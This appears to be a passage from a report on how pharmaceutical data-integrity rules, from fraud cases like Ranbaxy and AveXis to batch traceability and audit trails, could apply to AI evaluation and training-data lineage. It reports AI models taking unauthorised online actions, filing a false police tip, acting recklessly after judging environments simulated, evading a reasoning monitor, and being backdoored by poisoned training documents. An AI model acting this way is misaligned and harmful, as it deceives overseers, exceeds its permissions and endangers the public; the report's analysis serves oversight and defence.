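An installation check compares a system with its specification, so it can't show whether the specification is wise. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site when it was supposed to perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages.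 A check for an accidental connection would have found nothing wrong in either case. Anthropic has since changed the specification by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

### The model inside the environment

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company still believes that a properly sealed environment would have prevented the incidents, but the models would have had the same tendencies inside it.

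Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe, and had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted limits. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. An operational test of weighing software compares the result with a right answer, but nobody has agreed on an acceptable rate for this exercise, and Anthropic is unsure how well simulated results predict real-world behaviour.

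Some of the tools are also models, which makes them harder to validate. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught all but one of the incidents Anthropic examined closely. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Engineers can measure such a monitor's miss rate on planted cases, as they would for a filter, but the result may not hold for the next model, which may produce arguments that weren't in the planted cases.

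## How have drug companies falsified or lost records despite the rules?

Validation can show that a laboratory's software works, but it doesn't stop people from using the software dishonestly. In its 2018 guidance, the FDA reported that its inspectors had increasingly found data-integrity violations. These led to warning letters, court orders and import alerts, which let the agency stop a firm's drugs at the border. Some of the worst offenders had sensible written procedures, but the people responsible for enforcing them sometimes broke them.

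### Able Laboratories: the quality department falsified the tests

Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, had a procedure requiring any chemist whose test result fell outside the specification to tell a supervisor promptly and help write an investigation report. Prosecutors alleged that from about 1999 to May 2005 staff, including supervisors, conspired to hide failing results from the FDA.

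The Department of Justice's criminal charge in *United States of America v. Dilip Patel* concerns a chemist who became quality control manager and was responsible for making sure other chemists followed the procedure. It alleges that he supervised the falsification of test results for atenolol, a heart medicine, in 2003, and that in late 2004 he told a chemist to falsify dissolution results for a slow-release drug for attention deficit disorder. Dissolution tests measure how quickly a tablet releases its ingredient, which is especially important for a slow-release drug. According to the charge, he was following instructions both times. A second charge, in *United States of America v. Jose Concepcion*, alleges that another quality control employee falsified stability data for a painkiller in December 2001.

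Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007) reports that six employees of Able's quality control department had pleaded guilty by August 2007. They described a "secret project", directed from the top of the company, to forge laboratory notebooks and win FDA approvals. RAPS's *Four Disbarred by FDA* reports that staff also routinely retested failed samples until they passed. The rules forbid this practice, which the industry calls "testing into compliance".

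Drug companies usually guard against a dishonest chemist by having a second person check the work. This failed at Able because the checkers were part of the fraud. The quality department may have been separate from production, but it wasn't independent of the executives who wanted the drugs sold.

The scheme ended in May 2005, about six years after it began. Able discovered the faulty testing and stopped all shipments, and its shares lost 75% of their value in a day, according to the SEC, the US stock market regulator. The company recalled all its products after FDA inspectors cited multiple violations, and declared bankruptcy that July. Shashikant Shah, Able's former head of quality, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and was sentenced to 18 months. The FDA debarred Shah and three others, which bars them from much of the drug industry.

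### Ranbaxy: false dates on real tests

At Ranbaxy, an Indian generic drug maker, many of the false records concerned stability tests, which determine a drug's shelf life. A firm stores samples in chambers at a set temperature and humidity, then tests them at intervals such as three, six, nine and twelve months. It tells the FDA the conditions and intervals in advance.

In a letter to Ranbaxy's chief executive, the FDA (2009) wrote that inspectors at the company's Paonta Sahib plant had found hundreds of samples waiting in refrigerators in February 2006, and that the logbooks did not identify them. Ranbaxy later estimated that some had been there as long as 201 days. Cold generally slows chemical breakdown, so a refrigerated sample can look fresher than one kept at room temperature. The FDA also wrote that in some cases the company had reported results for intervals months apart when it had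 done all the tests on the same day or within a few days. Some production records bore the signatures of employees who weren't at the plant on the dates shown.

Ranbaxy then audited 129 of the refrigerated samples and found that every result was within specification, but all 171 related reports had wrong test dates. The passing results were weak evidence of shelf life because nobody could be sure how long the samples had aged or under what conditions. The corrections were also unreliable. For a cholesterol drug, one set of corrected reports disclosed up to 116 days of refrigeration, while another set for the same batches omitted it. Both sets listed three people as having prepared, checked and approved them.

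When Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013, it acknowledged that consultants had told the company about manufacturing violations in 2003 and 2005, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. It also admitted that it knew in January 2003 that a batch of its acne drug Sotret had failed a stability test, and that it kept distributing the batch for another 13 months.

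*Dirty medicine*, by the journalist Eban (2013), is the fullest account of what happened inside Ranbaxy, and draws on more than 1,000 confidential company documents. In August 2004, the head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked an engineer named Dinesh Thakur to compare the company's data with what it had told regulators. Within ten days Thakur's team had enough for a preliminary report. Late that year Kumar told a committee of the board that more than 200 products in over 40 countries had some fabricated data. He proposed pulling the affected drugs, repeating the tests and informing regulators. The committee didn't support him, and he resigned within two days.

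Thakur left the following April and wrote to regulators under a pseudonym in August 2005. The FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists what the government did next:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| June 2006 | Warning letter about the Paonta Sahib plant |
| September 2008 | Import alert for drugs from the Paonta Sahib and Dewas plants |
| February 2009 | Action under the policy on fraudulent applications, which suspended the normal review of applications that relied on Paonta Sahib data |
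| January 2012 | Consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce |
| May 2013 | Guilty plea and a $500 million settlement |

The guilty plea came almost eight years after Thakur's first message. The settlement consisted of $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million for civil claims, from which Thakur received about $48.6 million. Prosecutors had not charged any executives by the time Eban's article appeared.

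The Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* explains that the decree required Ranbaxy to hire outside auditors, withdraw applications that contained false data and set up an office of data reliability. These measures did not permanently fix the problem. Sun Pharma completed its takeover of Ranbaxy in 2015, and in 2023 the FDA invoked the decree again over a former Ranbaxy plant in Mohali. Citeline's *The Quality Lowdown* reports that inspectors had found backdated records there.

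### Vimta: patients with identical results

Thakur's investigation began because of Vimta Laboratories, another Indian company, which Ranbaxy had hired to run clinical tests of its AIDS medicine. When the World Health Organization (WHO) inspected Vimta, it found identical results for separate patients, according to Eban. Patients absorb and clear a drug at different rates, so their results should differ. Vimta's technical director told Eban that the company had carried out its studies as required, and that the studies weren't intended for submission outside India.

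In November 2004, Ranbaxy withdrew all seven AIDS drugs that Vimta had tested from the WHO's approved list and promised to retest them. Some AIDS advocates, who believed Ranbaxy was dealing with a rogue contractor, praised the withdrawal. By then Ranbaxy's board had heard that the problem was far wider. The WHO put the drugs back on its list in August 2005, the month Thakur first wrote to regulators.

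Kathy Spreen, a Ranbaxy executive in the United States, noticed a similar sign of invented data. In a chart of drug levels in the blood, Ranbaxy's version of a diabetes medicine matched the brand-name product perfectly. She was impressed until she saw the same perfect match for the acne drug. She asked colleagues in India for the underlying data, which they repeatedly promised but never sent. Spreen became suspicious because she could see the curves, and a summary with only the conclusion that the two drugs were equivalent would have hidden the problem.

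### AveXis: a warning before approval and a disclosure after it

AveXis, owned by the Swiss drug company Novartis, makes Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a leading genetic cause of infant death. Between 2017 and 2018, AveXis measured the potency of each lot in mice with a similar disease. Untreated, these mice die about 15 days after birth. Staff wrote each mouse's date of death on a card attached to its cage and copied it onto a data sheet. They calculated the lot's potency from the median survival time, so anyone who changed the dates could change the result.

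AveXis applied for FDA approval of Zolgensma in October 2018. On March 14, 2019, an employee reported that two senior executives had altered some of the data or told others to, according to the company's reply to FDA inspectors (AveXis, 2019). The FDA approved the drug on May 24. AveXis told the agency about the allegation on June 28, 106 days after the employee's report and 35 days after the approval.

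AveXis had a reasonable excuse for part of the delay. The two executives could see the company's quality system, so opening a formal investigation there would have alerted them. AveXis instead hired outside lawyers to investigate quietly, and the team compared thousands of records on individual mice. But by May 3, three weeks before the FDA's decision, the company had put both executives on leave and no longer needed secrecy. It opened the formal investigation five days later. AveXis argued that finishing its preliminary investigation first was standard industry practice, since its experts saw no effect on patients. That left the company to decide whether the evidence mattered to an application the FDA was still reviewing.

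In August 2018, staff had already found that survival times used to calculate one lot's potency differed from the actual values. Most were off by one day, which the company blamed on an ambiguous procedure. Four were off by between 2 and 19 days, in mice that normally live about 15 days. The FDA (2019) reported in its August 2019 inspection findings that the company had no record of investigating those four further. Inspectors also criticised the newer mouse test that AveXis used for commercial lots. The staff who recorded deaths for that test reported to a research manager, contrary to the company's quality manual, and weighed the mice on a balance with no audit trail.

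AveXis fired both executives, who had denied the allegations. It said that correcting the data did not turn any passing result into a failing one. In its *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy*, the FDA kept Zolgensma on the market because the evidence from human trials was still compelling, but warned of possible civil or criminal penalties. The agency closed the case in March 2020 without taking regulatory action (Brennan, 2020, *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action*). The company promised to report any credible allegation affecting a submitted application within five business days. The case suggests that a company may face little penalty for late disclosure if its product turns out to be good.

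### Intas: original records in the rubbish

At a plant near Ahmedabad owned by the Indian company Intas, inspectors found torn original records in the waste. The FDA's warning letter *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2023) describes plastic bags full of them under a stairwell, in a scrap room and on a truck outside. The records included slips from laboratory balances and reports from Karl Fischer tests, which measure the water in a sample. One analyst had poured acetic acid into a bin of balance slips, and a colleague said he had seen the same analyst destroy other test records.

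The rules required Intas to keep these originals, but the analyst whose work a paper balance slip documents is often the first person to hold it. An analyst who dislikes a result can weigh the sample again and destroy the first slip, which may be the only evidence of the first attempt. The torn records don't show how many results Intas hid this way, and their destruction makes that harder to find out.

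The inspection was in late 2022, and the FDA sent the warning letter in July 2023. By then inspectors had visited another Intas plant nearby, where they found that staff had manipulated particle and defect counts to keep products within the rejection limits, according to Eglovitch's *FDA warning letters address CGMP, clinical study plan failures* (2023). Intas may have punished workers over the inspection results, but the FDA said it should have acted against managers too, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Balances Urgent Need For Platinum Chemotherapies* (2023).

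### What technical controls could have stopped

Better equipment would have made some of these frauds much harder. If Intas's balances had sent every weight to a server that analysts couldn't edit, destroying the slips would have achieved little. Automatic time stamps could have exposed Ranbaxy's same-day tests. The table covers the main types of failure, including three computer problems that the FDA's guidance addresses.

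| Failure | Example | Could a technical control stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The audit trail is missing, or nobody reviews it | AveXis's balance had no audit trail | Mostly, but a person still has to review the trail and act on what it shows |
| Staff share a login | Any of several analysts could have changed a result | Yes, with individual accounts, unless staff lend each other their passwords |
| An analyst has administrator rights | The analyst can change the clock or delete a file | Yes, if someone outside the laboratory holds those rights |
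| Staff run unofficial tests | An analyst labels a real sample as an equipment check, and runs the official test only if it passes | Partly: the system can save every run, but a reviewer has to notice the mislabelled one |
| Staff enter false dates or values | Ranbaxy misreported when it tested its samples | Mostly, if an instrument creates the entry, but rarely if a person does |
| Staff destroy records | An Intas analyst poured acid on balance slips | Yes, if a copy already exists somewhere the analyst can't reach |
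| Managers order the fraud | Able's supervisors said the forgery was directed from the top | No |

Technical controls are weakest when data is first recorded. A person had to decide when each of AveXis's mice had died, and an audit trail would preserve a false first entry. Even with a perfect audit trail, a record can also contain real measurements of the wrong product. Former employees told Eban that Ranbaxy sometimes tested brand-name drugs in place of its own.

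Managers are harder to control because they decide who holds the passwords and who reviews the logs. At Able, the head of quality was part of the conspiracy, so giving the quality department exclusive control of the audit trail might have helped the fraud. An AI company would have the same weakness if the executives who want to release a model could also overrule the people who keep its test records. Keeping a copy outside the company would make records harder to alter, but it wouldn't stop managers from ordering employees to create false ones.

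In the Ranbaxy and AveXis cases, insiders exposed problems that the companies had missed or ignored in their routine controls. At Ranbaxy, Thakur suffered for doing so. After Kumar resigned, company auditors spent ten weeks in Thakur's department, and Ranbaxy accused Thakur of viewing pornography at work. Thakur says the company's IT staff planted the evidence. He later hired guards for his home because he feared for his family.

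An insider's word may not be enough without records to support it. Ten days after Thakur first spoke to FDA officials, the agency announced that it had approved another Ranbaxy AIDS drug. An official told him that the approval had come before he made contact and only proof of fraud could reverse it. Tips and records are most useful together, because inspectors can use a tip to decide which records to check, and those records can show whether the tip is true.

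### What inspectors missed

FDA inspectors passed the Paonta Sahib plant in December 2004, before they had Thakur's help. When they returned in February 2006, they found that staff routinely discarded raw data, which a written company procedure allowed. Eban attributes the different result to inside information about where to look, though the plant may have changed in those 14 months.

Even then, the FDA gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice, which was standard for an overseas inspection. An internal FDA memo had warned that the company fabricated documents overnight during inspections, and recommended that inspectors collect any document the same day they requested it. In January, Thakur told the agency that senior managers were staying at the plants to produce the paperwork. Inspectors still found serious violations, but the company had had weeks to prepare for the inspection.

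The FDA inspected 11% of foreign drug plants and 40% of domestic ones in 2009, according to a report Eban cites from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Foreign inspections could last less than a week and came with weeks of notice, while domestic ones were unannounced and could last six weeks. The FDA later increased its foreign inspections, but Scientific American reported that in 2022 the agency inspected only 3% of the Indian sites that make drugs for the American market. At that rate, if sites were chosen at random, each would be inspected about once every 33 years on average, which would be a weak deterrent even with excellent inspectors.

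The FDA was also slow to act on what it knew. In the nine months after Thakur first made contact, the agency gave Ranbaxy six new approvals. In 2011, after accusing Ranbaxy of submitting false data, the FDA let the company keep the exclusive right to launch the first generic version of Lipitor, a very popular cholesterol drug. Sales of the generic reached $600 million in six months. A year after the launch, Ranbaxy recalled millions of the pills because some contained tiny glass particles. The FDA told Eban that it had acted appropriately, given the evidence it had at the time and the limits of its authority.

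### When the offender makes half the supply

Action against a drug maker can hurt the patients it is meant to protect. The Intas plant made about half of the U.S. supply of cisplatin, a cheap and widely used chemotherapy drug, according to the Office of Senator Warnock's *Letter to Commissioner Califf re Chemotherapy Drug Shortage* (2023). Intas chose to stop production after the inspection, and eight months later the plant had reportedly not restarted.

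Doctors turned to a related drug, carboplatin, which then ran short too. Clinics across the country rationed both, often prioritizing patients who might be cured, according to The Cancer Letter's *Richard Pazdur discusses root causes of cisplatin and carboplatin shortage*. Other manufacturers couldn't easily make up the shortfall, because these drugs need special sterile production lines and the FDA has to approve any expansion.

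The FDA didn't order the shutdown. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Cavazzoni Criticizes Plant Shutdown That Triggered Serious Cisplatin Shortage* reported that the head of the FDA's drug centre criticised the firm for suspending operations without contacting the agency first. By June 2023, the FDA was letting the plant export cisplatin and carboplatin again if each batch passed an independent review. It had concluded that patients were better off with closely checked drugs from a plant with untrustworthy records than with no drugs.

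The FDA would face this problem often if it tried to shut down every offender. An academic told Congress in 2023 that companies with FDA warning letters from the previous 26 months filled a quarter of all American prescriptions. Low prices have also concentrated production in a few plants, so the agency's threat to stop sales is least credible against the suppliers that patients depend on most.

An AI regulator could have the same difficulty if hospitals and other essential services came to rely on one developer's model. Switching it off because of falsified safety records might harm the public more than leaving it on for a while. The regulator could decide in advance which uses could continue temporarily and who would check them. It would also have more freedom to act before release, when nobody yet depends on the model.

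## Can training data be traced as a drug's ingredients are?

Drug makers number every delivery of every ingredient and record where it goes, so they can usually identify the products affected by a bad delivery and withdraw only those. AI developers could keep similar records for training data and use them to find every model trained on a bad source. Removing what those models had learned from it would be much harder than recalling a drug from pharmacies.

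### From the supplier to the pharmacy

Suppose a factory buys 500 kg of lactose, a common filler in tablets, from one production lot. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the factory must record the supplier's name, the supplier's lot number if known, the quantity, the date of receipt and its own receiving code. If the supplier is a middleman, the factory must also list the original manufacturer where it can.

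The lactose then goes into storage, and under the eCFR's *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures*, nobody may use a lot until staff have sampled, tested or examined it and the quality unit has released it. When operators make a batch of tablets, one person adds the lactose and a second verifies the addition. If automated equipment adds it, the Code of Federal Regulations requires only one person, to verify the addition. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) also requires the batch record to identify the specific lot used.

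The factory also has to reconcile its use of each lot. If the batch records account for 480 kg of the 500 kg lot of lactose and 15 kg is still on the shelf, 5 kg is missing. Someone may have spilled it, or an operator may have written the wrong lot number in a batch record. In the second case, a recall based on that record would miss a batch.

If the supplier reports that the lactose was contaminated, the factory looks up the receiving code, lists the batches that used the lot, and checks where it shipped them. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a distribution system that makes this last step easy. The factory can also search in the other direction. If a patient returns a bad tablet, it uses the lot number on the bottle to find the batch record, then each ingredient lot, and then other batches made from those lots. Recall guidance in the same code advises firms to keep distribution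 records for longer than a product's shelf life and expected use.

### The same record for training data

A developer could build most of this for training data. The table shows what each entry would let it find.

| Drug record | Training-data record | What the developer could find |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and original manufacturer | Web address or vendor, and the person or model that wrote the text | Everything from a bad source |
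| No close equivalent | Licence and terms of use at the time of collection | Text that the developer had no right to use |
| Date of receipt | Date collected | Pages copied after someone hacked a site |
| Test results and release | Each filter, its version and its decision | Documents that a faulty version let through |
| Weight added | Mixing weight, meaning each source's share of the training data | How much of the source the model saw |
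| Time of each production step | Order of use | The last checkpoint saved before the bad data |
| Batches made from the lot | Checkpoints and released models trained on the data | Which models to fix or withdraw |

Mixing weights matter because developers often use some sources more than others. They may show a model a good encyclopedia several times and a web crawl only once. Developers don't have to store the order in which the model saw each document. Software usually shuffles the data with a random seed, so a developer that keeps the seed, the code and the exact dataset can reconstruct the order.

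*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a signed record of dataset versions, sampling rules, code versions and seeds. The record also contains a hash of the finished model, so a developer could not pass off one model's record as another's. A literature review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), describes a general move in research from editable logs towards hash-based records of this kind.

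The last row of the table is longer for AI than for drugs because developers fine-tune models into new models and train other models on their output, whereas a tablet is never an ingredient in another company's tablet. A full record would also have to list these derived models.

### Where scraped text falls short of ALCOA+

A web crawler can easily meet some of the ALCOA+ attributes. It can timestamp each page as it collects it and write every date in the same format. The record can also be accurate even when the page is wrong, because the developer only has to show that it collected that text from that address.

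Scraped text is the hardest training data to make attributable. A crawler can record a page's address but often not its author, who may have copied the text or generated it with a chatbot. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work by the Data Provenance Initiative, which documented ambiguous or missing licensing and attribution details across widely used datasets. A developer who receives a dataset without these details may be unable to recover them.

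The requirements that records be original and enduring are also difficult to meet. Developers strip menus, adverts and code from a page before training, and by the time anyone questions the result, the page may have changed or disappeared. Developers could archive the raw page, but privacy law or a court order may require them to delete some of what they hold. Complete records would also include the rejected documents, which can outnumber those kept.

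The FDA also wants firms to preserve the link between data and its metadata, the contextual information needed to understand it. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes what can happen without that link. Anthropic had published transcripts of experiments in which it gave a model a fictional account of its own training, involving an invented chicken company called Jones Foods. About 150,000 of these transcripts entered Opus 4's pretraining data without the prompts that set up the fiction. An early version of Opus 4 then sometimes acted as though it had been instructed to protect Jones Foods.

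Anthropic dealt with this by training the model further on better answers to the same prompts, which eliminated most but not all of the behaviour. It also had to stop relying on related tests for this model. Anthropic's newer transcripts contain a marker string that filters can search for.

### Fifteen billion fingerprints

Keeping a hash of every document is surprisingly cheap. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and the average document has 1,000 tokens. A hash from the common SHA-256 method takes up 32 bytes, so

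15 trillion ÷ 1,000 = 15 billion documents

15 billion × 32 bytes = 480 gigabytes

The list would fit on a laptop, while the text itself, at roughly four bytes a token, would take about 60 terabytes. The estimate for the list may be high. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) gives totals for the open model OLMo 2 that work out at about 1,460 tokens per document, and at that length the list would shrink to about 330 gigabytes.

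The developer can commit itself to the whole list by publishing a single hash, using a structure called a hash tree or Merkle tree. Take four documents, A, B, C and D, with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The software hashes *a* and *b* together, does the same with *c* and *d*, and then hashes the two results together:

root = H( H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*) )

where H is the hash function. If anyone changes a document, its hash changes, and so does every hash above it, up to the root.

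To prove that C is on the list, the developer supplies C, the hash *d*, and the combined hash H(*a*, *b*). A checker hashes C to get *c*, combines it with *d*, combines the result with H(*a*, *b*), and compares the final hash with the published root. The checker does not need to see A, B or D, which is useful if they are private or confidential.

Each extra level doubles the number of documents the tree can hold. Thirty-three levels hold about 8.6 billion documents and 34 hold about 17.2 billion, so a list of 15 billion needs 34. A proof contains one 32-byte hash per level, or 1,088 bytes in total. A writer who wanted to know whether a particular article was on the list could receive the proof in a short email.

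*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) suggests publishing the root in a log that nobody can edit retroactively and having the training program check its data against the root before it starts. This would expose any change made after publication. But the proof only shows that a document is on a list. A developer could publish the root of one list and train on something else, skip half the listed documents, or add a pirated library. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes the root as binding a trainer to "the exact dataset used", but more accurately acknowledges that its scheme protects the integrity of records and doesn't prove that the training was correct. To show that it used the listed data, a developer would need evidence from the training run itself.

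Proving that a document is absent is harder still. If the developer sorts the list by hash, it can show that the document's hash is missing by revealing the two neighbouring entries it would fall between. But changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, so this rules out only an exact copy.

### The dataset that Anthropic left out

A much shorter list, of datasets instead of documents, can reveal a different kind of mistake, such as leaving out a whole dataset. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 were far too willing to follow harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. When told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, one version looked for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic discovered that it had mistakenly omitted the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It didn't think this was the sole cause,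 and fixing the behaviour took several other changes to the model's training.

A drug maker's batch record includes a copy of the approved formula, so a reviewer can check the ingredients used against it. Training software could similarly compare the hashes of the loaded datasets with an approved list and refuse to start if one is missing. Anthropic learned of the omitted dataset when a model tried to buy nuclear material. If the dataset had been on such a list, this check would have caught the omission before training.

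### A few hundred documents

A tiny amount of data can change a model, so developers who track only their largest sources could miss data that matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger and wrote normally otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough to cause this.

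The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens, but the attack worked about as well on them. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, which the researchers chose because they could measure it during pretraining. In smaller experiments, they also trained a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and fine-tuned another to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching attack. 250 documents may not be enough for a frontier model, which may be far larger and go through much more training afterwards, but it would still be risky to assume that a larger dataset reduces the danger.

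Testing a sample, as drug makers do with each lot, would probably miss such an attack. If someone hid 250 poisoned documents among 15 billion, a random sample of one million would have only about a 1.7% chance of including any of them:

1,000,000 × 250 ÷ 15 billion ≈ 0.017

The reader would then have to recognise that the document is poisoned. A hash list doesn't help detect poisoned documents either, because it includes any that arrived before the developer made the list. Lineage becomes useful once someone finds one bad document, since the developer can search for others from the same website, contractor or week.

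### Traits hidden in numbers

Even a careful reader may find nothing wrong with data that passes on a trait through subliminal learning, an effect Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They took a "teacher" model that had some preference, such as a love of owls, and used it to generate data on an unrelated subject, such as lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the preference and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student often acquired the preference too.

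van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect with animals and extended it to politicians. When a version of the Qwen model trained on an ordinary model's numbers, it named Donald Trump as its favourite politician about 0.06% of the time. When it trained on numbers from a teacher told to love Trump, the figure was about 78%. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from an ordinary model's, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.50 is guesswork. The effect was weaker in a second model, Gemma, and almost absent in a third, Ministral.

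The effect may also depend on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, a cheaper method that freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also largely vanished if the student's system prompt changed between training and testing. In one setup, a student gave wolves as its answer 50% of the time with the prompt it had trained on and 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% before training. These results suggest that the danger to a frontier model is smaller, at least if its developer trains all the parameters.

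Developers should still record which model generated their synthetic data. Doing so takes almost no effort, and nobody can reliably identify the model later by reading the text. The record may also help them judge the risk of subliminal learning, which *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. That may be the case when a developer trains its next model on its last one's output.

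The record needs the teacher model's exact version and instructions as well as its name, because in the reproduction the biased teacher differed from the ordinary one only in its system prompt. Drug makers follow a similar rule when they list the original manufacturer behind a supplier. If a developer buys worked examples from a vendor, the model that wrote them corresponds to the original manufacturer.

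The record should also include graders. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a student model can pick up a hidden trait from the scores another model gives its answers, even though the student trains only on text it wrote itself.

### Working back from an answer

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and its OLMoTrace tool lets users search that data for the source of an answer. The tool compares an answer with all 3.2 billion documents used to train OLMo 2, including those used in fine-tuning, and highlights passages that match word for word. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer because Ai2 has already sorted the whole collection alphabetically from every possible starting point, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary.

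In one example, OLMo correctly solved a math competition problem, and the tool found a step of its calculation verbatim in the fine-tuning data. But Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as the cause of an answer. The model might have written the same words without that document, and a document that shaped the answer may share no phrase with it. Methods that estimate a document's influence need too much computing power to run on trillions of tokens.

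Small changes can also defeat exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens but poorly on those longer than 15, because each new name interrupted the match.

OLMoTrace would work for any developer that holds its own training data, even if the data stayed private. It would be a good way to start an investigation, but a drug maker tracing a bad tablet has better evidence, because the batch record lists what went into the tablet. An investigator using OLMoTrace has to infer the source of a model's output from training text that resembles it.

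### Why a model is harder to recall

A drug recall can remove unsold tablets from sale, but it can't retrieve those patients have already swallowed. Similarly, deleting a document from a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so the document's effect spreads through the parameters and mixes with the effects of later training.

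The surest way to remove a document's influence is to retrain the model without it, which could be very expensive for a frontier model. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, demonstrated a more targeted method that repeats only part of the training. If a developer has logged the order of the data, the random seeds and the other settings, it can return to the last checkpoint before the unwanted document and replay the rest of the run with that document blanked out. In a test on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the replay matched, bit for bit, a separate run without the data.

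The developer has to plan for replay before training, and the demonstration used a single chip, while a frontier run needs thousands. Replay saves the most work when the unwanted documents all come late in the run, and it saves little when they are scattered. If 250 of them appear at random points, the first will appear on average 1/251 of the way through, so the developer would have to repeat more than 99% of the run.

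Most research on "unlearning" looks for ways to adjust the finished model that take less computation than retraining it. Researchers disagree on what the word means. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, would reserve it for removing the influence of a precisely specified dataset. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call that "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour.

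The difference matters in a recall. If a developer completely removes the influence of one article about a virus, the model will retain whatever it learned from a thousand others. Removing it may satisfy the article's owner, but not a regulator worried about biological weapons.

In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research up to August 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues warn that a model may stop giving an answer while still retaining the information behind it. Researchers test for this by rephrasing questions, briefly retraining the model or compressing it, any of which can bring back supposedly forgotten material. Even removing the information from the model may not be enough, because a chatbot can also retrieve it from a search index, a cache or its saved memories of earlier conversations.

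In November 2026, the best methods for removing facts from a trained model were still inadequate. Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven of them, mainly on facts about invented authors. They checked whether each method removed the facts, preserved the model's other knowledge, hid from outsiders which facts it had removed, and left the developer with evidence of the removal. No method passed all four tests, and ten damaged the model's other knowledge too much.

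Tiwary and colleagues then added a step that improved the results considerably. The original model drafts an answer, and software rejects the draft if the original model assigns it a much higher probability than the unlearned model does. But the original model stays in use, with everything it learned from the unwanted data. By Xu and colleagues' definitions, this is closer to suppressing the data than removing it.

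If none of these remedies is good enough, the developer can withdraw the model. With full lineage records, it would know which of its other models had used the same data or learned from the withdrawn model's output. It could switch off any that it runs, but it couldn't retrieve copies that others had downloaded.

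## What must a training-run log contain to serve as an audit trail?

Lineage records show what went into a model. An outsider also needs a record of the training run to learn what the developer did with those inputs. Every developer keeps some kind of log because engineers need one to find faults, but medicines regulators expect more from an audit trail. The current Annex 11 (European Commission, 2011) asks firms only to consider building an audit trail into their systems, based on a risk assessment. The draft revision requires one and gives much more detail.

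### Who, what, when and why

Under the European Commission's draft, if people can create, change or delete data or settings in a system, the software must log what they do. Each entry must identify the user, what changed, the old and new values, and the date and time. A reader learns little from "learning rate set to 0.0001" without the figure it replaced. When a user changes a value, the software must ask for the reason and record it. It must write each entry as the event happens, not at the end of the process.

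Nobody may edit the audit trail, and it stays switched on. If anyone can turn it off or change the system clock, doing so must create an entry, and only an administrator with no role in production may have that power. Someone who wasn't involved in the work reviews the entries. The firm must also be able to produce a complete copy that a reader can search and sort, so a locked file isn't enough.

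Drug laboratories inject samples into a chromatograph, an instrument that separates the ingredients and plots each one as a peak. An analyst who sees a bad peak forming might abort the run and start again, so the FDA also expects the software to save data after every injection, including aborted and incomplete ones, instead of waiting for the end of the set. The firm should investigate and justify each aborted injection. Engineers abort training runs too, often for good reasons, and nobody can count the failed attempts by examining the finished model.

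### Telemetry

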